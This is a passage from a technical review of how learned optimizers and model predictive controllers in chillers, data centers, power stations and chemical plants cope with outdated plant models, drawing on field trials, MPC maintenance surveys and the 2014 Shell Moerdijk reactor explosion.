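To detect problems, the team used automatic checks for missing or implausible measurements and regularly compared BCOOLER's commands with those the old controller would have given. If BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, control returned automatically to the old controller, and someone at Trane had to flip a switch to give it back to BCOOLER. The team discovered some data faults only by watching closely or by finding that BCOOLER had lost control of the plant. The automatic return to the old controller therefore often revealed faults too, but only after BCOOLER had broken a limit.

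### The 47-degree setpoint

One episode shows how a useful belief about plant dynamics can become dangerous. Each chiller held its setpoint using a sensor at its own outlet, while the 45 °F limit applied to a separate sensor on the building's water supply. The two should have read about the same, but the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher, so a setpoint of 45 °F gave a supply reading of 43 °F. BCOOLER used a setpoint of 47 °F and got a supply reading of exactly 45 °F, which saved energy because warmer water takes less work to produce.

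Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement that BCOOLER discovered. They did not observe what happens when a technician corrects the faulty sensor, so the effect is inferred from their figures. It depends on which sensor was wrong, and the disagreement alone is not enough to determine which one.

| With the setpoint at 47 °F | If the chiller's sensor read 2 °F high | If the supply sensor read 2 °F low |
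|---|---|---|
| True supply temperature before the correction | 45 | 47 |
| Supply reading before | 45 | 45 |
| True supply temperature after | 47 | 47 |
| Supply reading after | 47 | 47 |

If the chiller's sensor was wrong, BCOOLER controlled the water temperature correctly until the repair, which makes the water 2 degrees too warm. If the supply sensor was wrong, the water had been too warm all along even though the records showed perfect compliance, and part of the energy saving came from exceeding the temperature limit. The readings are identical in both cases, so only an independent thermometer could show which sensor was wrong.

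In the first case, the water is still at 45 degrees immediately after the repair, and both sensors show 45. Because this is 2 degrees below the setpoint, the chiller's own control loop lets the water warm. For those few minutes, the only warning is that two sensors that used to disagree now agree. Engineers could watch for this with little effort, since the team already plotted one sensor against the other for periods when a single chiller was running, and a recalibration showed up in that plot as a clear jump.

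If the sensors had always differed by 2 degrees during training, all ten networks could make the same wrong prediction. Suppose they learned only the average difference. After 30 days of old records and one new day, that average falls from 2 to about 1.94, so the next day's setpoint is still 46.9. After 30 new days, the setpoint is 46.

If 2 degrees was more than the tolerated amount, the old controller would probably take over first, and a 45-degree setpoint would then produce 45-degree water. But an operator who didn't know about the recalibration might reasonably conclude that the fault had passed and switch BCOOLER back on.

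Two degrees of excess warmth makes a shopping center less comfortable, but the same sequence of events could be serious in a plant that relies on cooling to control a reaction. It could happen there even if the technician and the equipment all worked properly. In the shopping center, the technician repaired a sensor, the chiller held its setpoint, and the optimizer used a relationship that had held in all its records.

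### What the BCOOLER trials measured

BCOOLER cut energy use by 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other, in trials of about three months each. It alternated daily with the old controller. The team compared hours with similar weather and load, and left out the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's result. BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the old controller.

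Alternating days is a good design for measuring energy but a weaker one for measuring safety, because a slowly developing error usually had only about 24 hours to grow before the other controller took over. A hazard analyst would also be particularly interested in the hours after a handover, when a controller starts from conditions it did not create. The trials ran mostly in mild weather between summer and winter. A cooling plant has the least room for error when the weather is hot and the load is high. BCOOLER also saved the least energy in those conditions, because the equipment was near its capacity and the controller had few options.

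The savings grew over the trial, but the team could not say how much of the growth came from learning, from software fixes or from cooler weather. Rawat classifies the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

### A data center controller trained on narrow records

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report on two server rooms that host a large Chinese video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which blow air past pipes of cold water. The researchers' controller sets each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes, as PID loops did before.

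The controller in service is a direct policy that takes about 80 measurements as inputs. A separate network that models how heat moves through the room helps to train it. The designers built that network around a map of which sensors are near which cooling units. They also made it predict forward and backward in time, with a penalty if the two predictions did not match. These features reduced its prediction error. But matching the two predictions does not determine the size of a gain, since a model in which the water valve has no effect could also match perfectly.

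The training data covered 20 months in one room (roughly 180,000 records) and 15 months in the other (roughly 140,000). It had the same defect as BCOOLER's first data. Staff had seldom changed the temperature setpoints, so fan speeds and valve openings varied little. BCOOLER's team could replace its old records with data from exploration, but Zhan and colleagues trained their policy without experimenting on the live rooms and penalised it for straying from the recorded commands. The penalty probably contributed to the safe results, and it would keep helping as long as the old commands provided enough cooling.

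In 2024, the controller ran for a total of more than 2,000 hours, spread over many runs. It used 14 to 21 per cent less cooling energy, relative to the servers' consumption, than the PID loops, and the air reaching the servers never exceeded the 25 °C limit. In the longest comparison, which lasted 14 days, it controlled only four of one room's ten units. PID loops ran the other six and could have partly compensated for any shortfall. The main results for control of every unit come from a 24-hour run in one room and a run of about 55 hours in the other.

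The team mainly studied changes in server load. When one rack's load dropped sharply and then rose, the policy adjusted its unit promptly, while a neighbouring unit under PID control hardly responded. The prompt response is a strength, but the servers' power consumption is one of the policy's inputs, so the test concerned its state belief. A clogged filter or a rack in a new position would change how each unit's fan affects the temperature at each sensor, and the trials did not isolate such a change. Zhan and colleagues propose collecting new records and retraining every few months. Between retrainings, staff could run the training network alongside the policy to watch for such changes.

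To avoid jerky commands, the software sends the equipment the average of the policy's last five outputs. After a sudden rise in load, only a fifth of the policy's correction reaches the equipment at first, and the full correction takes 20 minutes to arrive. The old records came from PID loops without this averaging, so a policy trained on them would not have learned to allow for the delay. In STPA, this is a possible cause of a command that comes too late.

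The team also built a small test room with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C, where it could tolerate mistakes. Two other learned controllers, both trained on the room's records, let the air get too warm. The new controller kept it cool enough in six-hour runs at three different loads. Training on records from the same plant can therefore produce a safe or an unsafe controller, depending on the training method.

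Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one commercial data center and that a penalty in the reward may not ensure safety in unusual conditions. Their penalty for each sensor is proportional to ln(1 + e^(*T* − 25)), which is about 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at the 25 °C limit and 1.31 at 26 °C. The penalty therefore begins below the limit, but because it rises smoothly through the limit, enough energy saved elsewhere could outweigh a small violation.

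### DeepThermal and the coal it assumes

Zhan also led the earlier work on DeepThermal, so two of the three deployments share a lead researcher. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to recommend settings for 30 to 50 combined controls in a coal-fired power station. Mills in the station grind the coal, burners mix it with air and burn it, and the heat turns water into steam for a turbine. The control-room screen shows each recommendation beside the current value and marks large differences in red.

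DeepThermal's policy learned from a mixture of plant records and simulated operation. The simulator was a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Its designers divided it into grinding, burning and steam stages, in the order in which they affect one another. It learned from one or two years of records taken every 20 to 30 seconds. The team left out older records because the equipment had since changed and deteriorated, and it planned to retrain the models every few months. BCOOLER's team also removed records, but did so because they contained too little information about the commands.

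Coal varies in its chemistry, so a power station routinely faces changes of feed, which BCOOLER never did. DeepThermal takes the coal's properties as inputs, so they are part of the state belief, and a new coal does not make the model outdated if the training records included similar coal. Where no sensor supplies the properties, someone types them in on the main screen. If the station starts burning a different coal and nobody updates the entry, the policy will give advice for the previous coal, even if every sensor is working. An analyst should ask who enters the new values, how long the laboratory takes to supply them, and whether the screen shows the entry's age.

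Zhan and colleagues did not fully trust their simulator, so they used two filters on the simulated data. The first adds small random changes to the simulator's inputs and measures how much its output varies. If the output varies a lot, the training procedure discards that simulated step as unreliable. The second is a data-density check, which reduces the reward for combinations of conditions and commands that are rare in the real records:

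reduced reward = reward / (1 + *κ* × shortfall)

The shortfall is how far the combination's estimated density falls below a threshold. With *κ* at 5, the value used in benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward.

The first filter conflicts with what BCOOLER's team learned. Their problem was a network that did not respond to its inputs, but this filter treats a strong response as a sign of unreliability, so a simulator that wrongly ignores a command appears more reliable. The filter would also tend to remove conditions in which the plant truly is sensitive, and these may be the hazardous ones. Removing them might be prudent, since it stops the policy from exploiting doubtful predictions there, but the policy can then learn about those conditions only from the real records.

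The filters' thresholds were also hard to set. In tests on a simulated running robot, a permissive threshold for the first filter worked better with one set of records and worse with another. Both filters operate during training, so they cannot alert an operator that the boiler has changed since then.

Most of the tests at the power stations lasted an hour to an hour and a half. At the Nanning station, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at three levels of output. At Langfang, the largest gain was from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent. These figures compare the starting value with the best value reached afterward, so an efficiency that only fluctuated would also show a gain. The tests had no comparison period under the operators' usual settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement DeepThermal caused.

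An hour is also too short for a boiler to foul much or, usually, for the coal to change much. Zhan and colleagues report safe operation at all four stations, but the published tests contain little information about how the quality of the advice changes over time. The operators are a safeguard because they can reject a recommendation that conflicts with what they know about the boiler. That safeguard may weaken if they start following the colored values out of habit.

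### A distillation column in Japan

A reinforcement learning controller at a chemical plant has run for longer. Yokogawa (2023), which makes industrial control systems, announced with ENEOS Materials that the controller would stay in service after running a distillation column for almost a year. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, still presented the project as a model for others in 2026. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and the article lists temperature, feed composition and heat among the conditions that vary.

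According to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Yokogawa's AI Implemented at ENEOS Materials Chemical Facility*, the field test on the column began with a 35-day run and resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version of the controller started up in April 2022, after the maintenance. The year of good operation that followed is therefore evidence for the new version, and doesn't show whether the old one would have worked after any changes to the plant.

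### How much safety a short trial can show

Reports from real plants are a small part of the research. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data center control methods. Eighteen used only simulation, two used a test installation or field trial, and three reported results from a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact numbers are uncertain, and the review would have missed unpublished industrial work.

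Where a trial did take place without violations, its length limits how low a violation rate it can demonstrate. Suppose violations happen at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which stays above 5 per cent until *λ* reaches about 3/*T*. For the data center's 2,000-hour trial, that is 0.0015 per hour, or about 13 violations a year. A controller with that rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing the trial without a violation. To show by this method that a violation happens less than once in ten years, a plant would need to run for 30 years without one.

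Even that calculation understates the risk from a stale model, because the risk is concentrated in the period after something changes rather than spread evenly over time. The number of changes therefore matters more than the number of hours. If each change has a probability *p* of causing a violation, the chance of getting through *k* changes without one is (1 − *p*)^*k*. At the same level of confidence, *p* could still be as high as 63 per cent after three changes without a violation, and about 10 per cent after 30. A trial of a few months may include two or three important changes, and a one-hour test may include none.

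The people who built or sold these systems also wrote the reports on them. Four of the data center study's authors work for a company that helped to fund it, and Zhan and colleagues use their project page to advertise jobs at an industrial AI startup that the team is building. This is no reason to dismiss the measurements. Luo and colleagues volunteered that their networks had ignored the commands, which is the most useful fact in any of these reports. But developers choose which trials to publish, and a trial that ends with the plant switching the optimizer off may never be published, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the published successes.

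Operators could supply much better evidence about outdated models from records they may already have. For each cleaning, recalibration or software change, they could publish the date, the plant response the optimizer predicted for its next few commands, the measured response, and whether control went back to the old system. Thirty such entries would be more useful for studying outdated models than another 2,000 hours of data from an unchanged plant.

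## Long-run records of model-based plant controllers

The record of *model predictive control* (MPC) is the best available guide to how long a fitted model stays useful. Since about 1980, MPC has done the same supervisory job as learned optimizers, using an explicit model that engineers fit to the plant. Learned optimizers have not run long enough, or through enough plant changes, to show how their models' accuracy changes over time.

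To set up an MPC, engineers usually change each command on the running plant and fit a small model to each output's response. Many of these models consist of a gain, a delay and a time constant. The controller uses these models to forecast the outputs over, say, the next half hour. An optimizer searches for the series of moves with the best forecast, sends the first move to the lower-level control loops, and starts again a minute later with fresh readings. It usually steers toward the most profitable steady state, which tends to lie at one or more of the plant's limits. An MPC's model of the plant's dynamics is therefore a table of numbers, separate from its control algorithm.

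### How long the benefits last

In the best-documented survey, a Japanese task force of 32 industrial engineers and 12 academics sent a questionnaire to companies on a national process-engineering committee. *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch from Routine Operation Data* (Kano, Shigi and colleagues, 2010) reports the results for 305 applications of model predictive control (MPC). The most common general complaint, at 26 per cent of answers, was that MPC tolerates model error poorly. Among maintenance problems, responding to deteriorating performance came second, at 33 per cent of answers, after the difficulty of passing on engineers' know-how. These percentages measure how often engineers named a problem, not how many controllers had failed.

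Most published failure rates come from people who sell products or services to prevent the failures. David Shook of Matrikon, which sold monitoring software, wrote in *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) that 25 per cent of model predictive control (MPC) applications fail within months. Another 40 per cent, with inadequate support and no monitoring, fail within about three years. Only 10 per cent, with both support and online monitoring, deliver increasing benefits. Shook does not say what sample these figures are based on.

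*Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally, Control Global, 2020) reports that plants turn off about 65 per cent of unmaintained projects in the second and third years. It cites Shook's article, a private communication and a consultancy's report from 2008. Shook's figures of 25 and 40 per cent add up to 65, so this figure may largely be Shook's. *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (Honeywell Process Solutions, 2019), also from a vendor, cites a survey in which users' benefits fell by 30 to 50 per cent within three years, but doesn't give the number of respondents. The figures roughly agree, but they are too closely related, and too useful for selling maintenance, to count as independent measurements.

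Records of running time look better. Shook quotes a Shell survey in which advanced controllers were on for 86 per cent of the time, and a study of ethylene plants that found 77 per cent. But a controller can be on and do almost nothing. In *Switching off*, Boder, a control consultant, describes a refinery optimizer that had been idle for a long time because operators had gradually narrowed the permitted range of nearly every variable until it had no room to adjust them. He has seen this "clamping" more often than any other problem with such controllers.

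Operators may turn an MPC off because they don't understand a move, even a correct one, and leave it off for the rest of the shift, according to Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015). A switched-off controller therefore doesn't necessarily have a bad model. The members of this group who work at Saudi Aramco, which maintains more than 100 MPCs, saw clearly better use of the controllers at sites where operators had attended basic training.

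Clamping an optimizer's moves to narrow limits reduces the harm from a wrong gain while the limits are in place, but it also makes the error harder to notice. Suppose the operators of the hypothetical reactor with the new catalyst had let the optimizer raise the inlet temperature by only 2 degrees. The peak would have risen from 435 to 440 °C instead of the predicted 438, an error that is easy to overlook. If an engineer later restored the full range to recover lost production, the optimizer would raise the inlet another 4.7 degrees, and the peak would reach 451.7 °C, over the limit of 450.

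### How often models need refitting

Experts disagree about how quickly models become outdated. Forbes and colleagues say that most chemical processes do not change very quickly or frequently, so they see little need for fast automatic updates. *Reimagine the advanced process control paradigm*, an opinion article in Control Global, argues that models often cannot stay accurate because many responses keep changing. They could both be right about different plants. A dissertation, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, gives the reported life of an advanced control project as 18 to 48 months, while process units last 20 to 30 years, so a unit would outlast 5 to 20 controllers.

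Plants don't necessarily refit their models that often. The closest these sources come to a refitting interval is Shook's remark that within five years a plant often starts a project much like the original one.

Refitting has become easier because software can now make small test moves while the MPC stays in control. In one refinery test that Forbes and colleagues describe, the software moved seven commands at once for about four days, much less time than the original test took. Engineers then compared the new models with the old ones. Forbes and colleagues insist that someone also find out what changed in the process, since engineers who don't know why a gain changed will have trouble supporting the updated controller.

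### Finding a wrong gain in routine data

A large MPC can contain hundreds of small models, so engineers want to know which ones are wrong before they disturb the plant. An obvious test is to correlate the prediction error with each command. If a model understates a command's effect, the plant's output should exceed the prediction whenever the command rises.

In closed loop, this test can blame the wrong command. The controller moves several commands together, so an error that one of them causes will correlate with the others too. The commands also respond to disturbances, which are part of the prediction error. Badwe, Shah and colleagues, in *Model-Plant Mismatch Detection in MPC Applications using Partial Correlation Analysis* (2008), remove both effects in five steps:

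1. Choose records from a period when the MPC's targets for its outputs changed often.
2. Work out how each command responded to those target changes, and keep only that part of it. The part that reacted to disturbances drops out.
3. Subtract from what remains anything that the other commands can predict.
4. Subtract from the prediction error anything that the other commands can predict.
5. Correlate the two remainders. A correlation too large to be chance indicates a wrong model for that command and output.

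They tried the method on a simulated plant with three commands and three outputs, after halving the model's gains between the first command and two of the outputs. For one of those two outputs, the correlations with the prediction error were:

| Command | Model | Ordinary correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gain too small by half | −0.63 | 0.38 |
| Second | Correct | 0.29 | 0.05 |
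| Third | Correct | −0.88 | 0.075 |

The ordinary correlation is strongest for the third command, whose model is correct. The partial correlation identifies the first.

The method makes no test moves of its own, but it depends on the target changes in the first step. Badwe and colleagues show that without these changes, the prediction error equals the command multiplied by a factor set by the controller's design. The records then describe the controller rather than the plant, as they did in the quiet plant whose estimated gain approached −1/*k*. Badwe and colleagues assume that the MPC's profit optimization will change the targets often enough, but this may not hold once operators have clamped the controller.

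Badwe and colleagues also applied the method to a kerosene unit at a Suncor plant in Alberta, where the MPC had performed badly since late 2006. Of the models linking its three commands to seven outputs, the method singled out two. A separate refit of the models supported this result and showed that some of the controller's gains had the wrong sign, meaning it had the direction of those responses wrong. They attribute this to changes in how the plant had run the unit since commissioning two years earlier. The refit used the same data and involved two of the same researchers, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent check would be.

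Large partial correlations can flag a wrong model but don't identify the error, since both wrong gains and wrong delays produced them in the simulations. *Detection and diagnosis of model-plant mismatch in multivariable model-based control schemes* (2018) develops a method that uses the ratio between the plant's response and the model's, which can separate errors in gain, delay and speed of response. Neither method can be expected to distinguish a changed reactor from a sticking valve or a recalibrated sensor, since all three change how readings respond to commands.

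A model can also be poor despite a clean result. *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch Using Stepwise Method for Model-Based Control* warns that the mismatch can be serious even when the partial correlation is small. Conversely, Tufa and Ka note in *Effect of Model Plant Mismatch on MPC Performance and Mismatch Threshold Determination* that a small but statistically significant mismatch may have no effect on control.

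Kano and colleagues try to ignore such trivial errors by adding artificial noise to the prediction errors. A standard statistical procedure then selects the past commands that still help explain the errors. As the noise grows, commands with slightly wrong models drop out and those with badly wrong models remain. In a simulated distillation column, the model's gain from one command to the purity of the top product was half the true value. With moderate noise added, the procedure selected ten past values of that command to explain the purity errors, and no past values of any other input. The column's targets and feed changed in steps during the run, so the data did not come from steady operation.

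More recent methods aim to need less movement. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) refits an MPC's model from routine data alone, but needs at least one target change every several months. It assumes that the plant ages over a much longer period, which may be true of gradual fouling but not when a crew replaces a catalyst during a shutdown. *Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch* (2025) aims to learn mathematical limits on the mismatch from data. In principle, engineers could design a controller to tolerate any error within those limits. According to Forbes and colleagues, almost all MPC software in 2015 could already estimate the uncertainty of its models, but the controllers made no explicit use of those estimates.

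### Neural optimizers at coal-fired power stations

Power companies began using neural networks to tune coal-fired boilers in the 1990s. The networks predict how small adjustments to fuel and air affect efficiency and the formation of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants. Their makers expected the models to become outdated. *Neural network-based combustion optimization reduces NOx emissions while improving performance* describes how Pegasus Technologies retrains its networks online to keep up with wear, maintenance and changing coal.

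A US Department of Energy project at the Baldwin power station in Illinois left a much fuller record. *Demonstration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex* (2008) covers work on three boilers from 2004 to 2007. James, McDermott and colleagues wrote it for NeuCo, which made the software and was to repay the department's share of the project's cost from later sales.

James and colleagues say that models can become obsolete within weeks, so the software retrained its networks every night. They trained two networks to the same accuracy, then stopped retraining one. In a seven-day plot, the retrained network follows the measured NOx more closely than the other. They conclude that the boiler's response to commands had changed. But the networks predicted NOx from the fuel and air adjustments alone, so a different coal could have shifted NOx and produced the same gap without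 changing that response. A simple offset correction would have removed a gap of that kind.

The software also tested adjustments that operators had rarely used. It shifted one at a time and kept the change if NOx fell; otherwise, it tried the opposite direction. These tests gave the networks data on rarely used commands, data of a kind that BCOOLER's first records lacked.

Baldwin is not a clean test of retraining after a major change, because the station fitted new burners to one boiler in 2000 and switched to low-sulphur coal in 2002, before the optimizer was installed. During the project, the networks did have to adjust to changes in the coal, whose heating value declined on average and varied between shipments.

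Retraining every night on the same inputs also could not make up for a missing measurement. Two of the boilers burn coal in cyclones, cylindrical furnaces from which molten ash must keep draining. NeuCo's team wanted to limit the air to reduce NOx while keeping the cyclones hot enough for the ash to flow, but could not measure that temperature directly. After difficulties in 2005, the team added hand-written rules that changed the optimizer's priorities when the flow deteriorated, before the problem became irreversible. The team later gave the networks readings from flame scanners as a substitute for the temperature. In STPA, the lack of a temperature measurement counts as missing feedback.

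James and colleagues report that NOx fell by 12 to 14 per cent against a target of 5, but efficiency rose by only about 0.7 per cent against a target of 1.5. Operators left the combustion optimizer on for more of the time as the project went on. *Long-Term Hybrid AI-Expert Combustion Optimization System for Coal-Fired Electricity Generation NOx Reduction* reports that a later system, which combines networks with expert rules, ran for two years with a service factor above 86 per cent. Neural optimizers can therefore stay useful for years with upkeep, but these figures are not evidence that the networks' gains were correct. A network could be wrong about a rarely used air damper without much effect on average NOx or running time.

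### From a table of gains to a network

Equipment wears at the same rate whatever kind of model controls it, so the MPC record is a fair guide to how soon a learned optimizer will need attention. Operators can clamp or switch off a learned optimizer for the same reasons they do so with MPC, and its engineers will also need to change the plant's inputs in ways that reveal a wrong gain. The decay figures reveal little about hazards because they measure lost benefits and abandoned projects. A controller can lose half its value without giving an unsafe command, or look profitable until it gives one, as the reactor's optimizer did.

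A neural network is much harder to inspect. Suncor's controller had at most 21 gains, one for each pair of command and output, and an engineer could check all their signs in an afternoon. Forbes and colleagues recommend simple models partly because non-experts in control can judge whether the numbers are plausible. BCOOLER's networks had 12 commands and 25 predictions, which gives 300 gains, and their values change with the operating point. The BCOOLER team's sensitivity tests covered a few dozen relationships. Some MPCs also use different gains in different operating regions, but engineers choose those regions and can list the gains for each.

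The statistical tests don't transfer directly either, because they check for a single error for each pair of command and output. Suppose the true gain is 2 at every load, but a network has learned a gain of 1 at low load and 3 at high load. Its prediction error rises with the command at low load and falls with it at high load. Over a record with equal movement at both loads, these effects cancel, so the correlation between error and command is zero even though the gain is off by 50% at both loads. Engineers can test each load separately, but they then need enough target changes at each one.

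An engineer can replace one faulty model in an MPC without changing the others, but retraining a network can alter all its gains, including those that were correct. Forbes and colleagues advise looking for the physical cause of each change, but nobody has time to do this if the network is retrained every night. A practical compromise would be to calculate the gains that matter to safety at a few fixed operating points after each retraining, and to hold back the new network if any of them has changed sharply and nobody can explain why.

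## What accident and hazard analyses have found about wrong beliefs

Engineers can look for the physical cause of a changed gain only if someone first doubts the model. Designers, operators and hazard analysts all held a false basic belief about a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Nobody questioned it for more than 35 years, and in 2014 the reactor exploded. The accident involved no learned controller. Investigators later traced the belief's origin and established why nobody had corrected it.

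### The catalyst at Shell Moerdijk

The Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015) describes the explosion of a unit that used hydrogen and catalyst pellets to turn a by-product into something useful. Staff replaced the pellets during a short shutdown and, at about 21:00 on 3 June 2014, began warming the two reactors by circulating hot ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid that Shell believed would not react with the catalyst. The warming seemed slow, so the operators twice added heat by hand. But the ethylbenzene was reacting with the pellets and releasing heat. Pellets that the liquid had not wetted could not shed this heat, and the reactors had too few temperature sensors to show the hot spots.

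The reaction also produced gas. At about 22:16, a protection system detected a high liquid level in a separation vessel and closed the route to the flare, which burns waste gas. The system was designed to keep liquid out of the flare, but closing the route also trapped the gas. The reactor exploded half an hour later. Burning pellets hit two people working nearby, and debris landed up to 800 metres away.

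In STPA's terms, the operators' unsafe control action was to add heat while the ethylbenzene was reacting with the catalyst. They were wrong about the reactor's state because no sensor showed the hot spots, a case of missing feedback. They were also wrong about its dynamics, because they thought the ethylbenzene only carried heat. If that had been true, adding heat would have been the right response to a reactor that warmed too slowly.

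Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* uses CAST, the accident-investigation counterpart of STPA. In CAST, the analyst identifies what each controller was responsible for, what it did that was unsafe, and which false beliefs and circumstances made that action seem reasonable. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the operators were wrong to continue after alarms had sounded and the process had crossed critical limits. Leveson puts more weight on what they knew. They expected alarms and fluctuating readings during a start-up, no display showed how fast the temperature was rising, and the control system was configured for normal operation. The board accepts much of this, and says Shell put the operators in a position where they could not foresee the consequences of their decisions. Better discipline about alarms might have stopped this start-up, but it would not have corrected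 the operators' false belief before the next one.

### A belief that was wrong before it was outdated

The belief rested on a test in 1977, when Shell heated ethylbenzene with the catalyst of the time to 130 °C and found no reaction. The company later changed catalysts without repeating the test. The board's report shows how much the pellets changed:

| Catalyst | Chromium(VI) by weight | Shell's test with ethylbenzene before the accident | Test after the accident |
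|---|---|---|---|
| CU-1808T, used from 1979 | 0.2–0.3% | No reaction found | Reacted |
| G-22-2, made up to 2010 | Low | None | Reacted |
| G-22-2, made after 2010 | 4.5–5% | None | Reacted |

Chromium(VI) is a form of chromium that makes the pellets give up oxygen more easily, and ethylbenzene reacts with that oxygen. The pellets loaded in 2014 contained at least 15 times as much chromium(VI) as the original ones, but had the same product name as the version from before 2010. Shell had selected G-22-2 as a direct replacement after suppliers tested how well it worked in production, but the suppliers prepared the catalyst for those tests without ethylbenzene. The newer pellets still met the agreed sales specification. Their safety data sheet listed about 5 per cent chromium(VI), but the board thinks that probably nobody noticed.

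The belief that the catalyst was nonreactive was wrong from the start, and the new pellets made the error more dangerous. When Shell's laboratory passed ethylbenzene over the catalysts after the accident, carbon dioxide appeared at about 100 °C, a sign of a reaction, even with the catalyst that had passed testing in 1977 (last column of the table). This complicates Leveson's account, in which science had originally proven the catalyst nonreactive and the catalyst then changed. Requiring a new test after every change of catalyst would probably have exposed the problem, but comparing each new catalyst with the original might not have, because the comparison would have relied on the 1977 result.

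The original error probably stayed harmless because the reactors in Moerdijk's first plant were completely full of liquid, which carries heat away well. In the later design, liquid trickles over the pellets in a thin film, and any pellets it misses can overheat. Shell calculated after the accident that the reactor needed 1,700 kilograms of nitrogen an hour to spread the liquid properly. The design book specified 475, and about 250 was flowing that night. Staff also began heating after 45 minutes of circulation, although wetting the pellets well takes at least six hours. Heating early would have been reasonable if the ethylbenzene had been inert.

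The same belief may have weakened the safeguards. Shell's designers thought a runaway reaction was impossible without hydrogen, so they treated the unit as less important for safety. The board suggests that this influenced the design, which had very limited pressure relief and an inadequate emergency stop. The case seems to support STPA's rule against crossing out an unsafe control action because a safeguard would catch it, since the safeguards' designers shared the operators' mistake.

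### What carries over to a network

Shell's own indicators gave no warning. A 2013 management review rated the plant's management of change and its learning from incidents green, and the number of large leaks had been falling. These measures could improve while the belief about ethylbenzene stayed false, just as the hypothetical reactor's bias-corrected prediction error stayed at zero while the gain in its model was wrong.

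The belief also determined which evidence Shell collected. According to *Boom what happened*, an article from the Dutch engineering society KIVI, Shell safety engineer Marion den Hollander said the company had left this reaction out of its runaway-reaction tests because the liquid was considered inert. An optimizer can miss evidence in the same way. If its network wrongly predicts that a command has no effect, varying that command does not improve the predicted result, so the optimizer leaves it unchanged and collects no data that could contradict the prediction.

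The Institution of Chemical Engineers recommends a rigorous review before any change to a plant or its procedures. Shell used a risk-screening form to assess the new catalyst, but the answers identified no dangerous reaction, and nobody ordered more tests. The reviewers' agreement with the designers and operators added little evidence, because they had all inherited the same assumption. Agreement among an ensemble of networks also adds little evidence when they were all trained on the same records.

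The comparison also fails in other ways. Shell's belief fitted into one sentence, and a basic laboratory test could check it, whereas a network's belief about a gain may exist only as a pattern in its weights. But after an accident, engineers can replay the recorded readings through a saved network and vary them. Leveson, by contrast, had to leave many questions about people's decisions unanswered because the official report didn't contain the information.

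People at Shell also received hints that an optimizer with a fixed set of inputs would not. In 2010 and 2013 the catalyst's manufacturer recommended preparing it with gas alone, though it did not rule out Shell's method, and an earlier incident at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, should have prompted a deeper investigation. Engineers could have changed their beliefs in response to these hints, but at Moerdijk they did not.

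Moerdijk also differs from the hypothetical reactor, where a stale gain caused harm in ordinary operation. The Moerdijk operators were unaware of a whole reaction, which occurred during a manual start-up, when a supervisory optimizer would often be switched off. Moerdijk is therefore weak evidence of what an optimizer would do with a false belief, though it is good evidence of how such a belief can survive for decades.

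### HAZOP and STPA at a fertilizer plant

It is hard to know whether STPA would have exposed in time Shell's belief that ethylbenzene was inert. Leveson lists the hazard analysts' mental model among the causes of the accident, and an STPA team that shared the belief could have made the same mistake. Leveson relies mainly on Jamal and colleagues' (2022) comparison of STPA with HAZOP for evidence of what STPA finds in a process plant before an accident.

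One study examined a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant, with both automatic and human control. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into service and produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, procedures and deviations such as "no flow". The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing cause was a missing requirement that a valve supplying seal gas close when the methanator, a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down.

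A separate team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire. It had less than half the people and less than half the time of the HAZOP team, and it knew less about the plant. It could ask questions, but it received answers based only on material from before the plant started operating. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections that the plant eventually made.

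This is an impressive result for a small team, but the researchers had picked a plant where HAZOP had already missed something important, so HAZOP could at best have tied. The comparison also covers only one system, with one team per method. A fair estimate of how often each method succeeds would need a set of plants chosen without regard to which method had failed there. Leveson, who created STPA, calls this the most scientific comparison available, but does not report how many recommendations the STPA team made. Without that number, nobody can tell how many unimportant recommendations the engineers would have had to read to find the important one.

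The flaw was also a missing command rather than a false belief. STPA's third step is well suited to finding such a flaw because analysts must ask what happens if a controller fails to close the valve when the methanator shuts down. They would find an optimizer's failure to cut the feed in the same way. Leveson's list of what the HAZOP overlooked does include missing feedback and operators' false assumptions about automation, which are closer to a wrong process model. But the comparison did not test whether STPA can find a wrong gain inside a network.

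### False signals and the monitor's own model

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied ordinary STPA to a neural controller in a planned flight test. The network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety filter would check each command and, if necessary, replace it with the nearest one that avoided a collision and kept the aircraft inside the test range. A second monitor and a human safety pilot could also take over.

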